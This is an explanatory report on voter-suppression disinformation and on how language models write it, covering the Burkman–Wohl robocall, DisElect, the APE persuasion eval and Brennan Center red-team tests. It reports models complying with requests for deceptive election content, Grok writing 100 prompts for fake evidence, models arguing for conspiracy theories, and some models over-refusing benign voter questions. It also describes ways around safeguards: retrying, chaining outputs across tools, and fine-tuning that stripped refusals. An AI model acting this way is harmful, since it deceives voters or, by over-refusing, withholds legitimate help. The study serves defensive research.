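# Large language models and false claims that discourage voting

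## False claims that discourage voting and why they can work

Misinformation is any false information, and disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Much election disinformation is about candidates and is meant to change how people vote, but some is meant to stop them from voting. A vote-discouraging claim is a false statement that makes an eligible voter who believes it less likely to vote. Examples include the claims that the police use voter records to find people and that the election is on Wednesday when it is on Tuesday.

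False claims that discourage voting are much older than large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) traces deceptions aimed at keeping minority citizens from voting back at least 25 years in the United States, first on flyers, then in robocalls (automated calls that play a recording) and online. Language models can now write these claims. How much that matters depends on what the models can produce, how people have used them in elections, and whether this changes what voters do. The evidence on these points varies greatly in strength, and it is easy to mistake evidence on one for evidence on another.

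### Four kinds of claim

An **invented legal risk** is a claim that voting or registering exposes a person to arrest, prosecution, debt collection, deportation or a similar penalty. In October 2018, a woman in Milwaukee found a flyer with the Department of Homeland Security's seal and a warning that immigration officers would patrol polling stations and that voters without proper documents might "risk immediate detainment". The flyer was fake, as the immigration agency told ProPublica (*ICE, Dispelling Rumors, Says It Won't Patrol Polling Places*, 2018).

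**Identity-theft and data-exposure fears** come from claims that thieves, companies or government agencies will get a voter's personal details. The best-documented case is a robocall that two political operatives, Jack Burkman and Jacob Wohl, sent out in August 2020. They told people that voting by mail would put their details in a public database used by police and debt collectors. The call therefore also involved an invented legal risk, and the two kinds of claim often appear together.

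A **procedural falsehood** is a false statement about when, where or how to vote, or who may vote. According to the Brennan Center, robocalls on the day of the 2020 Texas presidential primary gave the next day as the date of the vote. Anyone who trusted the call would have found the polling place closed. In another case, an online influencer shared a fake advertisement, made to look like Hillary Clinton's, that invited Black voters to "Vote from Home", although no state allowed voting from home by phone or online.

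A **fraud accusation** is a false claim that votes are stolen, altered or not counted. Before the 2022 elections, activists who believed such claims searched voter rolls for proof, using change-of-address lists and other patchy data. The Brennan Center reports that a handful of people in Georgia challenged close to 100,000 registrations, and that some eligible voters had to defend their right to vote at short notice.

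Fraud accusations and legal threats can overlap. Before the 2016 election, a hoax image spread on Twitter that appeared to show an immigration officer arresting someone in a queue to vote. BuzzFeed News, in *These Photos Do Not Show "Illegals" Being Arrested At Polling Stations*, traced several such pictures to old, unrelated photographs, one of them online since at least 2007. A reader who worries about illegal voting can take these pictures as proof of it, while a naturalised citizen may see them as a reason to stay at home.

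### The Burkman and Wohl robocall

Most deceptive campaigns leave little evidence to study. This one left emails, invoices, call records and sworn testimony, because the recording named both men behind it and the caller ID showed Burkman's personal number.

In January 2019, Jacob Wohl was looking for seed money for a "political intelligence" organisation, according to the March 2023 federal ruling against him and Burkman, a Washington lobbyist (*National Coalition on Black Civic Participation v. Jacob Wohl*, on FindLaw). His prospectus included a plan to build left-wing pages with large followings and then use them to tell followers not to vote. By the summer of 2020, he and Burkman had settled on mail voting as their subject, because many people were planning to vote by mail for the first time during the pandemic. Burkman posted a $1,000 cheque to Message Communications, which broadcasts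 recorded calls. Wohl advertised on Craigslist for a Black female voice and paid the actress $250. He then suggested sending the recording to "black neighborhoods" in seven cities.

On 26 August 2020, Message dialled 85,307 numbers in Cleveland, Minneapolis, Chicago, Pittsburgh, Philadelphia, Detroit, New York and Arlington, Virginia. Nearly 12,000 of the calls went to Detroit. People who picked up heard a woman who said she belonged to a civil rights organisation. She told them that if they voted by mail, police would use their details to track down old warrants and credit card companies would use them to collect debts. She added that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, wanted the records to track people for mandatory vaccination. These claims were false. A commissioner of New York's board of elections told the court that the state had no database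 used for these purposes. State law forbids using the statewide voter registration list for anything but elections.

The choice of threats was deliberate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, in *National Coalition on Black Civic Participation vs. Wohl*, argues that each threat drew on real inequities and so would resonate with Black listeners in particular. The committee represented the plaintiffs and is not neutral, but Burkman's own emails support its argument. Hours after the broadcast, he wrote to Wohl that he was getting angry calls back from Black recipients and congratulated him on the idea.

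Eight voters sued, and their statements describe in unusual detail how they reacted to the call. Four described fear, intimidation or worry. One of them, Andrea Sferes, had unpaid medical debt and found the message "highly persuasive". Another, Gene Steinberg, had an old nonviolent conviction and had planned to vote by mail. He voted in person instead, and later, after moving house, asked the election board to take him off the register. The other four were mainly angry. People who join a lawsuit aren't a representative sample of the households Message dialled, so their statements show that the threat could frighten people it applied to, but not how many it kept from voting.

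Some of the calls to the 85,307 numbers never reached a listener. The FCC's *In the Matter of John M. Burkman* (2023) records the defendants' argument that only about half of the calls could have counted as completed, and that many of the answered ones lasted less than 35 seconds. The defendants were trying to reduce a fine, so the figure deserves some suspicion, but anyone who uses this method will have some calls go unanswered.

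The campaign was still cheap. The two payments in the ruling total $1,250, about a cent and a half per phone number. The National Coalition on Black Civic Participation, a nonprofit that encourages voting, spent $10,000 to $20,000 in staff time and technology telling people that the call was false.

The first legal response was fast. On 28 October 2020, six days before the election, Judge Victor Marrero called the claims "manifestly false" and ordered the two men to send a corrective call to everyone who had received the original. Two days later he still could not tell from what they had submitted whether they had complied, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Enjoining False Robocalls About Voting by Mail* (2023). Everything after that came too late for the voters of 2020:

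- **Ohio.** Both men pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in October 2022. NPR (2022) reported the sentence as two years' probation, a $2,500 fine each and 500 hours of registering voters.
- **Federal regulator.** In June 2023 the Federal Communications Commission, or FCC (2023), fined them $5,134,500, which is $4,500 for each of 1,141 calls. These were only the calls to mobile phones, on 26 August and 14 September 2020, for which the law requires the recipient's consent. The offence was calling without consent, whatever the message. Techdirt, in *FCC 'Fines' Right Wing Bullshitters Wohl, Burkman $5 Million*, doubted that the government would ever collect, since the FCC has to leave collection to the Department of Justice.
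- **Federal court.** Judge Marrero found the men liable on every claim in March 2023, under voting-rights and civil-rights law. In April 2024 they settled for $393,000, rising to as much as $1.25 million if they failed to pay, as Democracy Docket's *New York Attorney General Announces Settlement With 2020 Robocall Perpetrators* explains. Message Communications had already settled for $50,000 and agreed to screen election-related calls.
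- **Michigan.** After years of appeals over whether the state's intimidation statute covered the call, both men pleaded no contest. On 1 December 2025 a judge gave them one year's probation, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025).

The last sentencing came more than five years after the call was broadcast, even though the culprits had identified themselves and, within two months, admitted in open court that the call was theirs.

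### Rumours of immigration officers at the polls

The Milwaukee flyer was one of a series of false reports about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people who are in the United States unlawfully. The paper flyer hardly spread. The woman who found it thought the graphics looked bad and called the district attorney, whose office received no other reports. The phone number on it, supposedly for reporting "illegal aliens", led to a real Homeland Security tip line.

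The rumour that ICE would patrol polling stations had much more success online. ICE denied it on Twitter on 24 October 2018, in a post that The Washington Times reproduced in *ICE agents will not patrol polls on Election Day*. In February 2020 a Facebook user claimed that ICE would be at every polling station that November and urged others to "spread this like wildfire". The fact-checker O'Rourke (2020), in *ICE says it's not patrolling polling locations on Election Day*, found no reporting to support the post and rated it false. The Brennan Center describes operatives targeting Latino communities with the same story in both elections.

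In those years the agency could flatly deny the rumour. By the 2026 midterm elections, officials were denying it with exceptions. The Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that officers would not patrol polling places but might go to one to arrest someone on a warrant or respond to a threat, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News, *Trump administration says it has no plans for ICE officers at polls* (2026). President Trump had not ruled out sending them. Real sightings added to the worry, though the ones that journalists followed up were innocent. Terpstra and Freeman (2026) found in *Border patrol agents spotted near Florida polling site were there to vote* that the agents had come to cast their own ballots. Terpstra's wider review, *Federal agents are ending up at polling places* (2026), found no deliberate attempt to interfere with voting.

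A rumour is harder to correct, and harder to warn people about, when the honest answer is "almost certainly not". Daniela Padilla, of the coalition Texas for All, said in *Warnings About ICE at the Polls* (Lacy, 2026) that rumours alone would spread fear and that even news reports about watching for ICE "could scare voters". An accurate warning is not a vote-discouraging claim, because it is not false, but it may frighten the same people as the rumour.

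### A model of the decision to vote

Political scientists have a standard way of writing down the choice that these claims try to influence. Anthony Downs supplied the core of it in 1957, and William Riker and Peter Ordeshook gave it its usual form in 1968:

R = pB − C + D

- **R** is the net reward from voting, compared with staying at home. The person votes if R is above zero.
- **p** is the probability that this one vote decides the election.
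- **B** is how much better off the person would be if their preferred side won.
- **C** is the cost of voting: time, travel, finding out the rules, and any risk that comes with it.
- **D** is whatever the person gets from the act of voting itself, whoever wins. Riker and Ordeshook had in mind mainly the satisfaction of doing a civic duty.

If a voter would gain $10,000 from her side's victory and has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding the election, pB is a tenth of a cent. If voting costs her $20 in time and travel and doing her duty is worth $25 to her, R is about $5, and she votes.

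Fears about legal trouble and identity theft raise C, the cost of voting. If a voter believes that voting will lead to a loss L with probability q, her cost rises by q times L. For example, if she believes she has a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000 to a debt collector or an identity thief, her cost rises by $10. Her net reward from voting, R, falls from about $5 to about −$5, so she stays at home. Her neighbour, who values the duty to vote at $60, hears the same claim and votes anyway. In this model, the claim changes the behaviour only of people who were already close to indifferent.

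The claim deters our voter even though she is 99.9% sure it is nonsense. A larger loss requires even less belief. If someone values the harm of deportation at $1 million, a 1-in-100,000 chance of it is enough to add the same $10 to the expected cost of voting. The size of the loss depends on the person, which is one reason for matching threats to audiences. A story about old warrants won't deter someone who has never been in trouble and trusts the police, however likely they think it is to be true.

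The threat in the Burkman and Wohl call applied only to mail ballots, so a frightened voter could still vote in person. The Covid-19 pandemic made the threat more harmful because it made voting in person worse for some people. Suppose a voter would pay $5 to avoid the effort of voting by mail and $8 to avoid a trip to the polls. If fear adds $10 to the first figure, the voter goes to the polls instead and is only $3 worse off. But a voter at high risk from Covid-19 might pay $30 to avoid the trip. That voter would still vote by mail and be the full $10 worse off.

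Fraud accusations lower p. A voter who thinks that half of all ballots like hers go uncounted should halve her estimate of p, but in the example this takes away only a twentieth of a cent, too little to matter. If fraud accusations keep people at home, they probably do so by lowering D, because there is little satisfaction in doing a duty that someone else will undo. Ben Hovland, a former member of the federal Election Assistance Commission, expressed this worry before the 2026 midterms. He told Fifield and Elkind (2026), in *Voting Experts Feared "Chaos" on Election Day. So Far, It Hasn't Materialized*, that the confusion and doubt the administration had created might make voters "sit it out". He offered no measurement of the effect on turnout.

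Procedural falsehoods can prevent people from voting without changing R. The Texan misled by the robocall had decided to vote and tried to, but a day late. A sense of duty doesn't protect against this, and a correction is useless once the polls have closed. Some procedural falsehoods also raise C. Aspen Digital's *Hyperlocal Voter Suppression*, a checklist of AI-related election risks, gives the examples of text messages about six-hour queues at a named school and a fake news site that invents a rule requiring two identification documents.

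The model has well-known weaknesses. The oldest is that pB is so small in any large election that almost nobody should vote unless D outweighs C. The model therefore attributes turnout almost entirely to D, but explains little about where D comes from. People may also greatly overestimate p, in which case fraud accusations could do more harm than the arithmetic above suggests. And people don't judge small risks by multiplying the probability of a loss by its size. Many pay more than $10 to insure against a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $10,000, while many others ignore such a chance completely.

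The most awkward problem in applying the equation to claims that discourage voting is that its terms are not independent. A threat counts as a cost (C) in the model, but people who recognise it as an attempt to stop them voting may become more determined to vote, which raises D as well. Half the robocall plaintiffs were angry, which is at least consistent with this. The equation is useful for identifying which terms a claim affects, but it cannot show whether the claim raises or lowers turnout overall. That requires turnout data.

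### Language models and refusal

People wrote all the claims described so far. A language model can write similar claims, and some basic facts about these systems help explain when it will.

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, used to calculate a probability for every possible next word or word fragment in a text. Its developer sets the weights by training. The model predicts the next fragment in a huge body of existing text, an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and this repeats an enormous number of times. To produce new text, the program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the end and predicts again. No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. A model that has learned the form of an official election notice can produce one with the wrong date as fluently as one with the right date.

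After this first stage, a model will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good replies, including refusals of harmful requests. Human raters or other models then score its answers, and developers adjust its weights to favour answers that score well. The model learns to refuse in this second stage, but refusal is a learned tendency rather than a fixed rule, so a model may decline a request in one wording and fulfil it in another. Researchers measure this tendency by giving the model batches of harmful requests. The compliance rate is the share it fulfils, and the refusal rate is the share it declines.

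A model can reach a 100% refusal rate by refusing every request, but it would then be useless to voters. Someone who asks a chatbot whether an old conviction bars them from registering uses much the same words as someone who wants to invent a legal risk. Refusing the legitimate question is over-refusal, which can itself discourage voting, because a voter who cannot find out the rules may stay at home.

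A developer's control over misuse also depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the developer's computers, and users reach it through a website or a paid connection. The developer can add filters, monitor for suspicious use, close accounts and replace the model with a corrected version. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, without the developer's monitoring. The downloaded model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but the user can weaken or remove them with further training, and the developer cannot take the file back.

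## How language models come to write false election claims

Hosted models have repeatedly written false claims about voting in tests, often when researchers simply asked for them. Someone who wants such claims may therefore not need an open-weight model with its refusals removed.

### Why refusal training misses these requests

Refusal training works best when the harm is clear from the request itself. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, so a model can learn to refuse nearly every such request. But a false notice about voting does harm only when someone passes it off as real. A teacher might want the same notice to show a class what a fake looks like, and a fact-checker has to write down a rumour to rebut it. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation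 operations*, call such requests "dual-intent" and suggest that refusing all of them would be excessive.

Many parts of a campaign are also harmless on their own. An operator who wants a rumour to look popular needs short profiles of made-up residents who will repeat it, and can ask for one of a retired bus driver in Leeds without mentioning an election. Even the part that contains the falsehood may look ordinary, because councils do move polling places and officials sometimes postpone elections. A model without current local information can't tell an invented change from a real one.

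Users can also hide their purpose. Free Systems' *The Dictatorship Eval*, a 2026 test of whether models will assist would-be authoritarians, presents each scenario at six levels of difficulty, from a blunt request to one that seems innocuous. The scenarios include seeding disinformation. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted many of the blunt requests. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the Chinese model DeepSeek refused relatively few, so their users have little need to hide their purpose.

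When a request doesn't show its purpose, knowing who sent it would help, but a model can't verify this. An election office and someone impersonating it can type the same words, so a model that helps one will also help the other.

Stricter training reduces misuse but also makes models refuse more honest users. In an invented example, 10,000 people ask a chatbot for a text about immigration officers at polling places, and 50 of them mean to deceive voters. A model that refuses 90% of the deceivers and only 5% of everyone else turns away 45 deceivers and about 500 honest users. Honest users probably do far outnumber deceivers in practice, so even a low rate of over-refusal would affect many people.

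The deceivers can also retry a refused request, which may succeed later because models choose their words partly at random. If each attempt had a 90% chance of refusal and the attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would get the text about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that refuses one wording tends to refuse similar ones, and the developer may notice the repetition. But some campaigns need only one success, such as Burkman and Wohl's, which used a single recording for all 85,307 phone numbers.

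### The DisElect benchmark

Williams and colleagues, most of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, published a benchmark called DisElect in 2024 to measure how often models comply with malicious requests. It consists of 2,200 such requests and 50 benign ones that a voter might make in good faith. Half of the malicious requests are about voting in 50 British towns, and the rest involve false stories about 50 members of Parliament, such as an arrest for drug possession.

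The 1,100 voting requests follow the stages of an influence operation. Of these, 200 are for the opening of a news article, one for each of four false claims in each of 50 towns. Another 100 are for Twitter profiles of a left-wing and a right-wing resident of each town. The other 800 are for a tweet complaining about the false news, or a reply agreeing with such a tweet, again from both political sides.

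All four voting claims in DisElect are false statements about procedure: that the date of the vote is changing, that people can vote at any polling station, that a fingerprint counts as voter ID, and that a library card does. A voter who believed one of them might turn up on the wrong day, at the wrong place or without valid ID. None of them is about a made-up legal risk, like those in the Burkman and Wohl call, so DisElect's results don't show how often models will write that kind of claim. Models might refuse to write it more often, because a threat looks more sinister than a wrong date, but that is a guess.

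The researchers gave the requests to 13 models, from GPT-2 (released in 2019) to Llama 3 (April 2024), and had GPT-3.5 Turbo sort the responses into four classes. A response counted as "comply" if it gave the user what they wanted and as "refuse" if it explicitly declined. "Soft-refuse" covered responses that failed to serve the purpose without declining, such as a neutral text in place of a complaint. "Incoherent" covered incomplete or unreadable responses. On 100 responses that the researchers labelled by hand, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy was 96% for refusals and 86% for the other classes.

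The models refused 6.8% of the voting requests and 12.4% of the requests about politicians. They soft-refused another 21.4% and 17.5%, respectively. The five oldest models, which were bad at following instructions of any kind, produced 83.5% of all the soft refusals and incoherent responses, so caution doesn't explain all of the soft refusals.

Ten of the 13 models hardly ever refused, and only Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused more than 10% of the requests in any part of the test. The 13 models refused an average of 6.8% of the voting requests, so these three refused at most about 29% on average, even if they made all the refusals (6.8% × 13 ÷ 3).

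The requests partly explain the low refusal rates. The 100 requests for profiles contain no false claim, and one of the four stories about politicians is only that the politician approved a nuclear power station. A model can reasonably answer some of the requests in DisElect, and Williams and colleagues don't argue that it should refuse them all.

All three of the more cautious models refused much more often when asked to write as a right-wing resident than as a left-wing one. They were also more likely to refuse requests about female politicians than male ones, and about Labour politicians than others. They refused requests about Labour women most often and requests about Conservative men least often. This pattern is hard to defend, because a false claim, such as that a library card is valid voter ID, is equally false whichever side makes it. The models had apparently learned to associate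 certain political wording with harm, rather than to recognise false claims that could stop someone from voting.

Llama 2 and Gemma also refused some of the benign questions, so part of their caution applied to elections in general. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused none of the benign questions, even though it was one of the three models that refused malicious requests most. This suggests that developers can avoid some of the over-refusal that stricter training brings. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral each refused one benign question but none of the 2,200 malicious requests.

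DisElect resembles a real operation in its stages and in its choice of models, several of which run on an ordinary computer. The researchers worded each request only one way and never tried to get around a refusal, so a determined operator would have gotten more false claims from the same models. Readers often mistook the output for human writing. But the models are now old, and the test left out Anthropic's Claude and used only English, so the percentages mainly show how rarely models refused in 2024.

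### Willingness to persuade

A model can also argue for a false claim in conversation, and its developers may not have trained it to refuse to do so. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested whether models try to talk people into harmful beliefs and actions. Their test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), does not measure whether the attempts would succeed.

APE has 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that nearly everyone considers harmful, such as mass murder and human trafficking. The tested model is told to persuade a user of a statement as part of "a research study on persuasion". GPT-4o plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is at most 20 on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also labels each of the tested model's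 messages as an attempt to persuade or not, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini checks for refusals. Three researchers labelled a sample by hand, and the automatic labels matched their majority view 84% of the time.

None of the six categories is about elections, and none of the paper's examples concerns voting. The closest category is conspiracy theories, which Kowal and colleagues define as claims about a group's secret plan to do something unlawful or harmful. Most fraud accusations fit that definition, but invented legal risks fit it less well. Telling someone that it is dangerous to vote is also much less extreme than recommending mass murder.

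Inspect Evals' *APE*, a re-run of the test in a public library of AI evaluations, gives exact figures for three models from 2025. The numbers, from March 2026, roughly match the original ones. They are the share of topics on which the model's first message was an attempt to persuade:

| Model | Conspiracy theories | Controversial issues | Undermining human control | Clearly harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
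| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 96% | 93% | 3% |
| o4-mini | 13% | 61% | 20% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 rarely argued for atrocities but usually argued for conspiracy theories. A model can decline to argue for most conspiracy theories too, as OpenAI's o4-mini did. But o4-mini also failed to argue for 39% of the controversial issues, which include ordinary moral and political disputes where people may legitimately want the best case for one side.

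Kowal and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to help a user carry out the act in each of the 100 clearly harmful topics, and it refused every time. When told to persuade someone else to do the same things, it tried on 59 of the topics. The most likely reason is that its refusal training had concentrated on requests for practical help, while an instruction to persuade looks like a writing task. If there is a similar gap for elections, a model could refuse to help someone obstruct a polling place but still argue to a voter that going there is risky. APE doesn't directly test whether such a gap exists for elections.

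Refusals were also easy to remove, even in a hosted model. The researchers gave GPT-4o a little more training through OpenAI's service for customising models, in a way that got past the service's checks on training data. This cut its refusal rates on the five kinds of harmful act from between 9% and 39% to no more than 2%.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, did better than older ones on the worst topics and hardly ever argued for clearly harmful acts. However, they refused only 15% to 20% of the time on conspiracy theories and undermining human control. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, including those about mass murder. It argued for about 90% of the harmful acts when set to do little reasoning before answering, and about 25% on the high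 reasoning setting. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both settings.

Open-weight models were no more careful about conspiracy theories. *ape eval*, mutalibbek's small replication for an AI safety course, tested four of them on 100 conspiracy theories, and the models argued for 85% to 100% of the theories. It also found that the safety training of small models worked less well in Uzbek. This finding comes from one small project and covers one language, but it matters here because people who spread claims that discourage voting often target immigrant communities.

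APE resembles real election misuse less than DisElect does, because it tests one-to-one debates, and an operator needs posts, scripts and fake documents at least as much. The phrase about a research study in APE's prompt may also make the request look legitimate, although Gemini 3 Pro still argued for 75% of the harmful acts after the researchers removed it along with another sentence. The conspiracy results suggest that many models will argue for fraud accusations when told to, but they are much weaker evidence about threats of arrest or debt collection.

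### The Brennan Center's tests of 2026

Between February and August 2026, Brennan Center researchers first tried to get six chatbots to agree with false theories about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens. They posed as believers and borrowed material from the profiles and posts of real election deniers. Lawrence Norden, one of the study's authors, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that he had expected the chatbots to give in because they tend to flatter users and come to agree with them. The chatbots praised users for their patriotism but disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning.

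*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, also supports this. None of the six models in its September test affirmed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time. Some were less firm than others, with Meta's Muse Spark giving ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of the claims and Gemini to 18%.

The rebuttals in the Brennan Center's test often contained mistakes, and half of all responses had an inaccuracy or a bad citation. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a mild example. Asked whether a bribed election worker could rig an election, Claude rightly explained why this was implausible, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Errors like this matter more when people ask how to vote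 than when they ask about a conspiracy.

The theories were also old, and fact-checkers and courts have answered them many times. A model has much less to draw on when a false claim is a few hours old. Norden found some comfort in the repetitiveness of fraud accusations, since a new story about mail ballots usually resembles an earlier one. A local rumour about police or immigration officers has no such history of rebuttals, and sometimes, as in 2026, officials can't deny it outright.

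The researchers then tried to use the chatbots to make disinformation. They asked how to word requests for content that would convince as many people as possible, and all the chatbots gave advice. Next they asked for 100 prompts that anyone could paste into an image or video tool to produce fake evidence for election conspiracies. Most of the chatbots refused, on the grounds that this would help spread deceptive material.

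Grok wrote all 100 prompts. Its reply included a warning that some of the results could lead to civil unrest, but also a statement that election disinformation wasn't on its list of disallowed activities. Norden thinks this referred to Grok's system prompt, which xAI has published. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. In later runs, Grok's replies no longer included this reason, but it still wrote the prompts.

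The other chatbots' refusals protected voters less than it might seem, because an operator can enter the same prompts in any tool and needs only one chatbot that complies. The operator can then use that chatbot's output elsewhere. The most permissive popular model therefore matters more for this kind of misuse than the average one.

### Why a chatbot refutes a claim and helps to fake the evidence

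A chatbot that explains why mail voting is secure may also help someone make a picture of mail-ballot fraud, probably in part because the two requests call on different training. Models have seen a great deal of text debunking well-known election theories, and training rewards accurate answers when a user asks whether a claim is true. When a user asks for an image or a memo, training rewards a result that matches the description, whether or not the scene really happened.

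To refuse the right requests, a model has to judge how someone will use the result, and the request may contain no evidence of that. Checking the facts isn't enough, because almost every scene in a novel is false, and so is most satire. In the Brennan Center's tests, most chatbots refused once the purpose and scale were obvious. A request for one picture of a person at a drop box reveals much less about its intended use than a request for 100 prompts for deceptive material.

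Product design may add to the problem. Many chatbots send image requests to a separate generator with its own training and filters, so caution in conversation doesn't automatically carry over to pictures. The Brennan Center didn't test these explanations against each other, and measuring how much each contributes would require experiments inside the companies.

### Fake images and partial refusals

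Every image, video or audio tool that the Brennan Center's researchers tried produced some convincing fakes. According to Ahmed, these included a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, an official-looking federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and a raid on a voter registration drive. The tools sometimes added government seals or real officials that the researchers hadn't asked for, which made the fakes more convincing.

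The ballot-stuffing picture and the memo support accusations of fraud. The picture of the raid comes closest of anything in these tests to an invented legal risk, because a new citizen who believed it might well conclude that registering to vote can lead to arrest. But it is a single example, and it doesn't show how often models would produce such images or how they would respond to a request for a written threat.

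Some tools declined only part of a request. When researchers asked the video and image tool Runway for a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots, it drew the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The researchers then uploaded the picture to Gemini and asked it to change the mail to ballots, which it did. Neither company's safeguards dealt with the whole sequence, because Runway never produced a picture of ballot fraud and Gemini only edited an existing picture.

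Two versions of ChatGPT responded differently to requests for a fake Homeland Security memo. The slower version, which works through a request before it answers, declined to make one. It offered a memo marked as fictional, from a "Department of Hypothetical Security", and would not remove the marking. The fast version removed the marking when asked and restored the real department's name. Norden and Harris (2026), in *The Second AI Election*, conclude from tests of six popular models that users can easily get around the models' election safeguards.

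These tests come closer to real misuse than DisElect or APE. The researchers used publicly available products, kept trying after a refusal and carried material from one tool to another, as a determined operator would. They showed that such misuse was possible, but their few successes don't establish how often the tools comply. The tests also don't show that an operator gains much from the tools. The hoax picture of an arrest at a polling place that spread in 2016 was made without AI, by combining existing photographs of a queue of voters and an immigration arrest.

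In October 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, the Brennan Center repeated its image tests on six generators. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company. ChatGPT now answered requests about election fraud with cartoons, and its slower version refused to make the Homeland Security memo. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI made an image of a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, although it garbled some of the text.

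OpenAI's improvement may be narrow. In the same month, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) reported that the company's new image generator had illustrated false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases. Both results can be right, because NewsGuard tested claims about candidates and the Brennan Center tested claims about the voting system. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* found that popular image tools created election disinformation in 41% of cases. The three groups used different requests, so the figures don't show a trend, but the problem has lasted through more than two years of new models.

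The Brennan Center's researchers also gave the fake pictures back to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most of the chatbots got it wrong, even about pictures they had made themselves, and some attributed the pictures to real photographers or matched them to news events. A chatbot could therefore soundly rebut a fraud accusation and then assure the same user that a fake picture supporting it was genuine.

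The companies could fix part of this fairly easily, because many generated images now carry a hidden digital label. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, found that most chatbots didn't check for these labels, even after California began to require them in August 2026. Norden named Gemini as the exception. It read the label data, identified more of the fakes, and told users to look for other sources when the data was inconclusive.

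## From one message to a campaign

Burkman and Wohl needed one script, one actress and a list of phone numbers, but most influence operations need far more. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion or behaviour through false identities, fabricated content or deceptive amplification. The operator often runs many accounts that appear to belong to unconnected people who happen to agree. Campaign-scale misuse is the use of a language model to produce and manage many coordinated messages or accounts, rather than a single text.

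### What an operator needs besides a text

Before language models, an operator could produce messages in bulk cheaply by pasting the same text into many accounts or having a program swap words according to fixed rules. Williams and colleagues point out that anyone who sees several of the results can easily spot either trick. Hiring people to write the messages was the alternative, but it was expensive.

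Russia's Internet Research Agency, whose staff posed as Americans online before the 2016 presidential election, is the best-known example. According to Williams and colleagues, a team of 400 people published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at the operation's height, including blog posts, memes and comments. They spread these across 470 pages, accounts and groups and reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook alone. Researchers still disagree about the operation's effect.

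A language model could write 1,000 short posts in an hour or so, but it would not replace all 400 people. The figures come to two and a half items per employee per week. If a post takes 20 minutes to write, nine full-time writers could produce 1,000 of them a week. So either most of the staff did something other than write, or the two figures don't cover the same people. Running a network of false identities involves plenty of other work:

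| What a campaign needs | What a model can supply | What the operator still has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Many messages that differ | As many rewordings as the operator wants | Places to post them |
| Believable personas | Biographies, opinions and a consistent style | Accounts that platforms accept, with a history and followers |
| Local detail | Names of towns, schools and councils | Someone to check that the details are right and current |
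| Several languages | Fluent text in widely used languages | A speaker to check the others, and a way into each community |
| Replies to questions | An answer in character within seconds | Readers who care enough to ask |
| Coordination over time | Schedules, and software that follows them | Replacements for banned accounts, and a new plan when the old one fails |

Local detail and languages matter most to foreign operators, who have often struggled to pass as locals. Local detail also matters more in false claims about voting procedures than in most other disinformation. A complaint about a politician can be vague, but a notice that a polling place has moved has to name the polling place, and anyone who lives nearby will notice a mistake.

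### Whether readers notice the difference

Williams and colleagues tested whether people could tell such texts from human writing. They ran three experiments with 780 British participants each. The first two used a false story about a member of Parliament accused of misusing campaign funds, written from a left-wing perspective in one experiment and a right-wing perspective in the other. The third used a false report, written from a right-wing perspective, that the date of local elections was changing. Its participants all lived in London, where the story was set.

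The 13 models from the DisElect benchmark and a team of human writers each produced 15 versions of four texts: the opening of a news article, a Twitter profile, a tweet and a reply. Each participant saw one model's texts mixed with the human ones and marked every item as the work of a person or of AI. The researchers called their measure "humanness":

humanness = AI items marked as human ÷ all AI items

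A model scores 60% on tweets if participants take 9 of its 15 tweets for human writing. Random guessing would give every model about 50%. Nine of the 13 models averaged more than that, including Llama 3 at 62% and Gemini 1.0 Pro at 59%. On average, participants marked these two models' texts as human more often than texts written by people. Newer models generally scored higher. Size mattered less, and some small models that run on a personal computer did about as well as GPT-4.

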